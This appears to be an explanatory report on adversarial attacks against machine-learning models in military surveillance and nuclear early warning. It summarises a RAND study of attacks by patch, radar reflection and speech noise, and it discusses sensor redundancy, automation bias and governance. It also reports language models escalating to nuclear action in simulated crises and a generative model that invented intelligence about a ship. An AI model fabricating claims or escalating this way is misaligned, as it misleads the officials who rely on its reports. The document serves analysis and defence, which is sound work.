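| Kind of input and output | Known | Known in outline at best |
| Control over the input | Every pixel | Some of the objects or signals that the sensors observe |
| Queries | Thousands | Usually none |
| Feedback | A label for every query | Perhaps a visible reaction |
| Confirmation of success | Immediate | Rare and uncertain |

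Papernot and colleagues' attacker needed to know that the target took small greyscale pictures of digits in order to choose suitable seed images and format them correctly.

The difference in control can be written as a formula. Let w be the scene, v the viewing conditions, S the sensor and P the processing that follows. The model's input is then

x = P(S(w, v)).

An attacker in the laboratory sets x directly, but an outsider in the field can change part of w, has little control over v, and may not know S or P exactly.

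Even simple processing can weaken an attack. In the earlier linear example, with 784 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the attacker lowered the score by 0.784. Suppose the system first replaces every pixel with the average of its block of four pixels, and the signs of the weights within a block are unrelated. Many of the attacker's changes cancel out, and the score falls by 0.784 / 4 = 0.196 on average.

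An attacker who knew about the averaging would move all four pixels in a block together, in whichever direction did more harm. The four signs add up to 4 or −4 in one-eighth of blocks, to 2 or −2 in half of them, and to zero in the rest, so the average size of the sum is 1.5. Over 196 blocks, the score falls by

196 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.294.

Knowing the processing therefore makes the attack 50% more effective. The averaging still protects an image that scored +0.5, even if the attacker knows about it. A real model's weights would follow more regular patterns, so both effects would differ in size.

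The lack of feedback is a separate problem for the attacker. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its disguised vehicle has fooled an enemy's model, and that the enemy visibly reacts to only one in five vehicles it detects. If nothing happens, the chance that the disguise worked rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%.

Intelligence services have good reason to hide what they have seen, so the absence of a reaction is weak evidence of success.

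### What could narrow the gap

An attacker can use physics to infer the general kind of data a warning system receives. A missile's engine gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect, and a radar measures an object's position and movement. Physics alone does not reveal the system's resolution, its thresholds or how it combines sensors.

Public reporting can add details, for example that Northrop Grumman's software considers speed, shape and altitude. But knowing a model's inputs does not make them easy to change. A missile's speed and altitude depend on how it flies, so an attacker cannot adjust them as freely as the pixels in an image file.

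An attacker can learn about a military system more directly if it uses commercial components. The attacker can download any public network on which a military model is built and buy the same type of commercial satellite or receiver, but still would not know how the military processes the data.

Espionage could reveal that processing. Avin and Amadae describe traditional intelligence work through people in procurement, defence companies and military bases. They add that a state could use machine learning to search large volumes of trade, budget and logistics records for clues about which equipment a rival has installed. A state might also try to supply components for its rival's systems.

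Captured equipment could help even more, because an attacker who otherwise couldn't query the system could send it inputs and observe the outputs. Conventional forces sometimes lose equipment in battle, so systems they share with nuclear forces are more exposed to capture than systems that never leave a command centre.

Finally, an attacker can observe how the target responds, as Sun and colleagues' simulated attacker did by watching the other car. Military exercises and earlier incidents might provide similar information, but much more slowly, and the target may hide or stage its reactions.

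### RAND's test of what knowledge is worth

In a 2022 study for the research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether adversarial attacks would be practical in war. In their scenario, the US military uses three kinds of sensor to search for a valuable asset that an enemy wants to keep hidden. Cameras take ordinary pictures, synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path, and receivers intercept communications. AI systems analyse the data and combine the detections, and people review anything the systems report as present.

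The enemy could also use decoys to cause false detections, but Zhang and colleagues left deception for later research. Their evidence that it is hard to hide a vehicle therefore does not show that it is hard to cause a false alarm. This limits how far the study applies to nuclear warning, where a false report of an attack may be the most dangerous error.

The scenario also excludes an enemy who alters data inside US networks, because Zhang and colleagues reasoned that anyone with such access could launch more destructive attacks. Many of their experiments nevertheless gave the attacker full knowledge of the model or inserted the changes digitally, which they describe as the attacker's best case. Failure under these conditions is strong evidence that a method is impractical, but success is little guide to how it would perform in the field.

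The first experiment measured how much different kinds of knowledge help an attacker. The target was a small convolutional network that classified 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attackers used the fast gradient sign method, either on the target itself or on a substitute.

| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The target's design and parameters | 8% |
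| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Losing all this information made the attacker only ten percentage points less effective. Zhang and colleagues considered even the weakest attack strong enough to disrupt military operations. They also warned that the dataset may be so uniform that any substitute trained on similar pictures ends up close to the target. They did not report the size of ε, and a large ε would make every attacker look successful.

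The experiment also tested ignorance of the model more than ignorance of the inputs. Every attacker knew the size and format of the images and could change every pixel. In a further test, the researchers blurred the substitute's training images to represent an enemy with different sensors or resolution. The target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

Hiding how the inputs were processed had a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels in a way that the attacker could not easily copy, the attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But scrambling also destroyed patterns that the target model relied on, and the model's accuracy fell by 20%. They did not test attackers who had learned how the scrambling worked, so the result only shows how well it protects the model while the method is secret.

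An owner could also keep spare models to replace a stolen one, but would have to divide the training data among them to make them independent. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10% to 12% under the weakest attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. The spares would be useful after a theft, but the owner would be using a weaker model until then.

### A printed pattern in the desert

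Zhang and colleagues next tested whether an attack could work on a real object as well as in an image file. They drove a Jeep through a remote site with buildings, dense vegetation and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 120 metres. In some runs, they attached printed patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The patches came from a white-box attack on three models that detect vehicles in overhead images.

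The patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models when inserted digitally into images. The printed versions were much less reliable. At a height of about 30 metres, they prevented models from outlining the Jeep correctly, and in the published examples two models detected it as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the patterns clearly, and the patches had no effect.

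Zhang and colleagues blame the difficulty on the wide range of scales, camera angles and lighting in overhead images, and on objects that block the view. They give no success rates for different angles, light or distances, only a rough height limit. The detectors were also poorly matched to the task. None had a class for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often classified the unaltered Jeep as a building. The test used one vehicle at one site, so it doesn't show how patches would perform against a well-trained military system.

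The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances. A pattern seen from 7,600 metres has to be about 250 times as wide as one seen from 30 metres to look the same size to the same camera. But the estimate depends on the camera, because the number of pixels the pattern covers matters more than the distance, and surveillance aircraft can carry much stronger lenses than a small drone.

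Movement also helps the defender. If a patch fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still detect the vehicle in one frame in 100, or about every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues think that would be enough to follow the vehicle. Their calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools one is likely to fool the next. The gaps between detections could be much longer than 3.3 seconds.

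Some physical attacks work. Zhang and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a computer-vision model classify it as a rifle. Researchers holding an object in front of a camera can control how large it appears and how it is lit. A state hiding a vehicle from an aircraft has less control because it cannot choose where the aircraft flies.

The nuclear task closest to the Jeep test is using computer vision to search for mobile missile launchers. Both involve finding a vehicle from above, and the launcher's owner has a strong reason to hide it. The owner can change the vehicle's appearance but not the observer's sensor or route. A state that attacked the model this way would be protecting its own nuclear forces.

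### Radar and intercepted speech

The radar experiment was a simulation in which Zhang and colleagues added the bright reflection from a small metal reflector to images of military vehicles. They measured detection with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct only if the model locates the vehicle and identifies its type. The score fell from 57 to 32 when the reflection was at the centre of the vehicle, but did not change when the reflection was at a random place in the scene.

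After the researchers retrained the model on images with these reflections, its score recovered to 56. They also noted that bright reflections could lead a human analyst to look more closely. Transmitters that feed false signals to a radar could deceive people as well as AI, but they exploit how radar works rather than a weakness of trained models.

To study intercepted communications, the researchers used recordings of Mandarin speech. A model identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time, and an adversarial attack that adds barely audible noise reduced this to 70%. Simpler methods that needed no knowledge of the model did more damage. Adding ordinary static reduced accuracy to 56%, and cutting the recording's sampling rate by 10% reduced it to 32%.

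This was a hard test for the adversarial attack, which its designers built to fool transcription software, not software that recognises speakers. Against transcription software, it could reach 100% success with full knowledge of the model. But when Zhang and colleagues sent recordings by radio, transmission noise ruined the transcription of both the altered and the unaltered clips, so they could not measure the attack's own effect.

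They also cite a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs to query the model but doesn't need its parameters. It succeeded in 34% to 68% of transfer tests and 70% to 100% of tests in which the sound was played through the air. Many over-the-air tests take place in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the speaker, but Zhang and colleagues still concluded from these figures that attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use. Their finding about patches should not be extended to every kind of sensor.

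Combining sensors makes all these attacks harder, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera should not affect a radar. Zhang and colleagues did not test a combined system, but they examined a fatal 2018 accident in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Two of the car's three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. A situation that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another, even without an attacker.

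### How much protection the attacker's ignorance gives

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, mainly because attackers need a great deal of knowledge and lack practical ways to deliver the attack. Their experiments support the second reason better than the first. An attacker with no access to the model or its data still cut the model's accuracy from 73% to 18%, while an attacker with full knowledge could not fool the vehicle detectors once the drone was above about 30 metres.

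The study nevertheless advises the military to keep its parameters and training data secret, because every missing piece forces an enemy to use more resources. That advice is sensible, but some facts are hard to hide. Zhang and colleagues note that an enemy who learns that a system recognises images can be fairly sure it uses a convolutional network. Their study predates the wide use of vision transformers, so that guess is less safe today.

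They also argue that an attack can work only once if the defender discovers it, since developers can then retrain the model on the example. This limits the damage in routine surveillance but is less reassuring for nuclear warning, because developers may need days or weeks to prepare a correction, and leaders may have to act on a single warning within minutes.

The case for relying on the attacker's ignorance is that uncertainties multiply. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker has correctly guessed the sensors, the processing, the model's behaviour and the viewing conditions. With an independent 60% chance of being right about each, the attack succeeds with probability

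0.6⁴ = 13%.

A careful state would be unlikely to base a first strike on such odds, especially if it could not test the attack beforehand or confirm that it had worked.

But the defender cannot verify the 60% figure. If the attacker has obtained documents or equipment that raise each chance to 95%, the attack succeeds 81% of the time. The theft may leave no trace, and the defender's system will perform as well on ordinary inputs as it did before. A defender's estimate of 13% therefore depends on a judgement about how much a rival's intelligence service has learned.

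The attacker can misjudge the odds too. A state that believes its chance of success is 80% when it is really 13% may go ahead with an attack that a better-informed state would abandon. An attack that fails to fool the model can still be dangerous if the target discovers it and takes it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

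## How can a nuclear system be protected when its defenders cannot foresee every input?

The defenders of a nuclear warning system know how it works, but they can't know everything its sensors will detect in a war. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so no recording of one exists. An enemy may also imitate or hide an attack in a way nobody has thought of. The defenders therefore need safeguards that still work when an input is unlike anything in their tests.

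### Gaps in the data

Developers have extensive records of launches of older ballistic missiles. Newer types have flown less often, so developers fill the gaps with simulations. A simulated launch contains only the physics and enemy tactics that its designers thought to include. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, for example, a model may learn to dismiss a single one. The real recordings are also limited, because they come mostly from peacetime tests, when the warning sensors are intact.

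War would change the data that an early-warning model receives. The SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. After such damage, a model trained on data from an intact network would receive data with gaps and contradictions absent from its training data. It would still give an answer, because a classifier has to choose one of its classes, and its confidence might be high, as it was for the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

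Models that advise leaders have even less data to learn from, because there have been few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues think this shortage pushes developers towards large language models, which learn from general text. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment in which five such models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later experiment found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Because both experiments used simulated crises, the results justify caution but don't show how a model would behave in a real one.

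In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. He argues that no current simulation can capture the whole network during a real crisis, and considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

### Why passing a test gives little assurance

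If a model classifies all 10,000 recordings in a test set correctly, and future inputs come from the same source, its owner can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But random testing doesn't give the same assurance against an adversary, because an adversary who finds one of the remaining failures can use it every time.

The test also provides no evidence about scenes that the source would never produce, such as a new kind of decoy. Testers can search for failures deliberately, as in an adaptive attack, but they are limited to what they can think of. Other safeguards have to limit the harm from inputs the testers miss.

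### Sensors based on different physics

US early warning combines satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine with ground radars that track the missile later in its flight. A heat source that looks like a missile to a satellite will not, by itself, produce a radar echo. To fool both the satellites and the radars, an enemy would have to produce convincing heat and then matching echoes along a plausible path.

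Suppose that an enemy can fool each of two checks 60% of the time, and that the system raises an alarm only if both indicate an attack. If the checks fail independently, a fake attack fools both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they fail on the same inputs, it fools both 60% of the time, and the second check adds nothing. For two checks that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p),

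where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always fail together. A correlation of 0.5 gives 48%.

Correlation matters even more when the checks are reliable. Two independent checks that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both will fail about once in 900 cases. A defender who multiplies the two failure rates without testing for independence can underestimate how often both checks fail by a factor of more than ten.

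The protection also depends on how the system combines the checks, and on whether the enemy wants to fake an attack or hide one. The table assumes that the checks are independent and that the enemy can fool each one 60% of the time in either direction.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Enemy succeeds in faking an attack | Enemy succeeds in hiding an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 60% | 60% |
| Two checks, and both must indicate an attack | 36% | 84% |
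| Two checks, and either is enough | 84% | 36% |
| Three checks, and at least two must indicate an attack | 65% | 65% |

Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm makes a false alarm less likely but a missed attack more likely, because the enemy can hide an attack by fooling either one. A majority vote helps only if each check fails less than half the time. If three checks each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the vote fails 2.8% of the time.

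No arrangement of checks can remove this conflict, so a government has to decide which error it fears more. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing a stealthy attack can drive states to use more AI. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can more safely require agreement, since it could still retaliate after a missed warning.

Different sensors can also share a weakness, since their data may travel over the same communications line or pass through the same computer. A ground radar usually detects a distant missile later than a satellite does, because the missile first has to rise above the horizon. Waiting for the radar therefore uses up some of the few minutes available.

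### Separately built models

A defender could instead train two models on data from one satellite, which is cheaper but adds less protection because both models depend on the same sensor. If a false heat source produces exactly the same reading as a missile, each model gives the same output as it would for a real missile, so comparing the two models cannot reveal the deception. A radar provides information that the satellite never collected.

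Two models may make the same mistake even when the false reading is not a perfect match, because attacks often transfer between different designs. Using separate teams, designs and training data should make their errors less correlated. But data on missile launches are scarce, and Zhang and colleagues found that models each trained on a third of the training data were weaker.

A second model is still useful against ordinary faults, such as a programming error or a damaged parameter file. The owner can estimate how often the two models fail together by attacking each one and trying the inputs that fool it on the other. That estimate covers only the kinds of input the testers thought of.

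### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a Soviet attack after someone accidentally fed a test scenario into the warning system. Radar data showed no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. By one account, the president's national security adviser heard by phone of 220 missiles, then 2,200, and learned that the warning was false just before he informed the president.

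In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated with its highest confidence that the US had launched five missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds set off the alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the new system and reasoned that a US first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

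In the two US cases, the error arose in the computers, so comparing their output with separate sensor data could expose it. More screens connected to the same computers would have shown the same false attack. Petrov instead drew on his knowledge of how a state would probably start a nuclear war. A model trained only on satellite readings would not have had that knowledge.

All three were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well the same checks would resist deception. Unlike a faulty chip, an enemy would try to fake a matching radar signal and a believable number of missiles. Petrov's reasoning would not have protected against a fake attack of a plausible size, and it could have led him to dismiss a small real attack.

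The historical record is also short. One count lists 12 technical incidents between 1945 and 2017 that came close to accidental nuclear use. Even if all 12 were equally dangerous, the fact that none led to nuclear use is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% per incident.

### Authenticated data

Authentication protects data travelling from the sensor to the model. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and the time of sending. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the code does not match or the time is too old. An enemy without the key cannot alter a message or resend an old recording undetected. Keeping the key secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the owner can easily replace it.

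A valid code shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. A satellite that observes a decoy will send correctly authenticated data about it. In 1979, the false data came from inside the warning system, so authentication would have helped only if the computers had also labelled exercise data and kept it off the live displays.

The owner also needs to authenticate training data and software updates. Su and colleagues warn that a cyber operation could alter the data a decision-support system learns from, and that the resulting errors may be hard to trace because the models are opaque.

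### Narrow functions

A model with a narrow task has fewer ways to cause harm. Northrop Grumman, for example, was developing a filter for false missile tracks. An enemy who fools such a filter can hide a missile if the filter deletes tracks, but operators can still see every track if it only marks some as doubtful. The designers can also make it impossible for the filter to raise the alert level on its own.

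Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, but he considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions.

Narrowing one model's task is not enough if another system treats its output as fact. Shanahan worries most that errors could spread between connected systems, including conventional ones, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped the assessments they receive. He would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Leaders would then at least know which claims to check against other evidence.

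### A fallback without AI

Operators need a way to continue without a model if they stop trusting it. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems, based on a commitment technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The rule-based software already used for missile warning could take over some tasks, but it would probably do them less well, so an enemy might try to provoke a shutdown. Staff would also have to practise with the fallback regularly, or they might lose the skill to judge unfiltered data quickly.

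How the fallback interprets missing data is especially important. If a sensor stops sending data, a cautious design treats this as a lack of information, not as evidence of an attack. The Soviet Union's Perimetr system came closer to treating lost contact as evidence of an attack. Its designers intended it to give an officer in a bunker the authority to launch if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership. Experts disagree about how fully developed the system was.

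Any safeguard can itself cause an accident. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic safety feature repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

### Human confirmation

A person can contribute knowledge that no sensor collects, as Petrov did, but only if that person's judgement is independent of the model's. An operator who sees only the model's conclusion will probably be wrong whenever the model is, which makes ρ in the earlier formula close to 1. To reduce ρ, the operator needs the original readings, evidence from other sensors and enough time to compare them.

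People often accept automated advice without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Researchers have recorded it in flight simulators, air traffic control, medicine and exercises in telling friend from enemy. People trust a system more as its record improves, and may keep trusting it despite evidence that it is wrong.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews. In one case, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile. In the other, it was tracking a missile that did not exist. The operators trusted the system both times, but combat accidents cannot show how much of the error came from automation bias and how much from lack of time.

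A more accurate model could make the bias worse. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years on average and would detect 99% of real attacks, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year. The expected number of true alarms per year is 0.00099, compared with 0.1 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are real. If machine learning reduces false alarms to one every 100 years, the share rises to

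0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01) = 9%.

This is a great improvement, but 10 out of 11 alarms are still false, and most operators will never have seen the system make a mistake. In a severe crisis, a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is more credible. An enemy who wants to fake an attack therefore has good reason to wait for a crisis.

In some conflicts, defenders have almost no time to check anything. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister as saying that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Human confirmation in that time can be little more than a formality.

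Officials with more time can catch an error. Toyo Keizai's *The US–China Contest for AI Supremacy Carried a Hidden Risk of Military Conflict* relays a CNN report from September 2026 about a US operation that spring to board a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters. Intelligence had suggested that the ship was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An aircraft carrying armed troops had already taken off when officials looking for further confirmation found, minutes before the operation was due to begin, that a generative AI model had invented the claim. The model had apparently combined classified signals intelligence with information from the internet.

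Governments can also create more time by changing their nuclear policy. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before the incoming warheads land. A state that gives up this option, or keeps its land-based missiles at lower readiness, can wait for more evidence whatever caused the alarm. The extra time protects against errors that nobody foresaw, which none of the technical safeguards can guarantee. But an attack may destroy the land-based missiles, so the state needs other forces that would survive. Su and colleagues find that states appear to be holding more firmly to policies such as launch on warning.

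### Civil nuclear facilities

Civil nuclear plants may face similar problems, because designers want some advanced and small reactors to operate remotely or autonomously. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), produced for Idaho National Laboratory, covers six classes of attack on machine learning in such facilities: poisoning, trojans, backdoors, evasion, inference and adversarial reprogramming. University teams subverted machine-learning models in their tests, but these were research prototypes, so the results do not measure the danger to an operating plant. The recommended countermeasures for designers, regulators and plant operators include protecting the data and models, independent oversight of how developers validate them, and procedures for responding to an attack.

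### Whether to admit machine learning

Some specialists would keep machine learning out of all critical nuclear functions, because nobody can test a model on a real nuclear attack and a single error could be catastrophic. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, and that some uses may need an outright ban, but does not want to halt the adoption of AI. A ban limited to critical functions would not cover the intelligence and planning systems that influence them. Keeping AI out would also not prevent the kinds of errors by people and older computers that caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

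Others would allow machine learning where it reduces false alarms and people can check its output against other evidence. Agahi notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Scharre and Depp see opportunities as well as risks. To justify using a particular model, its owner would have to show that it reduces false alarms without missing more attacks. The available data can support that claim only for familiar kinds of input.

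Many governments have focused on human control, which is compatible with either view. Human control is necessary but, given the evidence of automation bias, insufficient. Su and colleagues quote experts who think that commitments to it, without benchmarks and rules to support them, offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

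In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, urges all nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards with AI in mind. NTI describes AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems, whereas Shanahan wrote a year earlier that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI, since some existing warning software follows written rules.

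### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. Their commitment is not binding, and it covers the decision itself, not the warnings and analysis that lead to it. The 2022 US promise to keep a human "in the loop" is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision. But it is still debatable whether, for example, filtering missile tracks is a critical action.

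France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. In 2024, those three states and Pakistan endorsed an international blueprint for military AI that also calls for human control of nuclear decisions. According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear systems by late 2025. But the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces had said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was impractical for now. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control because they think it may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

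UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further than the US-China statement by demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, including any that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

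The United States also objected to a separate resolution on military AI. Its delegation warned that the resolution could lead to centralized global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Su and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on AI capabilities that could give them an advantage. They suggest smaller steps, such as agreeing which features of AI each side finds destabilising, setting standards for testing, and adapting crisis hotlines. States could also agree on how to behave in dangerous situations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for incidents at sea in 1972. Su and colleagues consider only a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons achievable soon, because no state is thought to have such a weapon in operation yet.

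By late 2026, the largest nuclear powers had made no public agreement along these lines. The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February. In November, Xi met US President Donald Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported talks on the subject around the summit, but Pravda.Ru is a weak source. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and made no arms-control commitments. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* mentions no promise about AI either.

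Any future agreement would be hard to verify, because a state that promised to use only well-tested models in its warning system would have great difficulty proving it to a rival. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give results all experts would accept.
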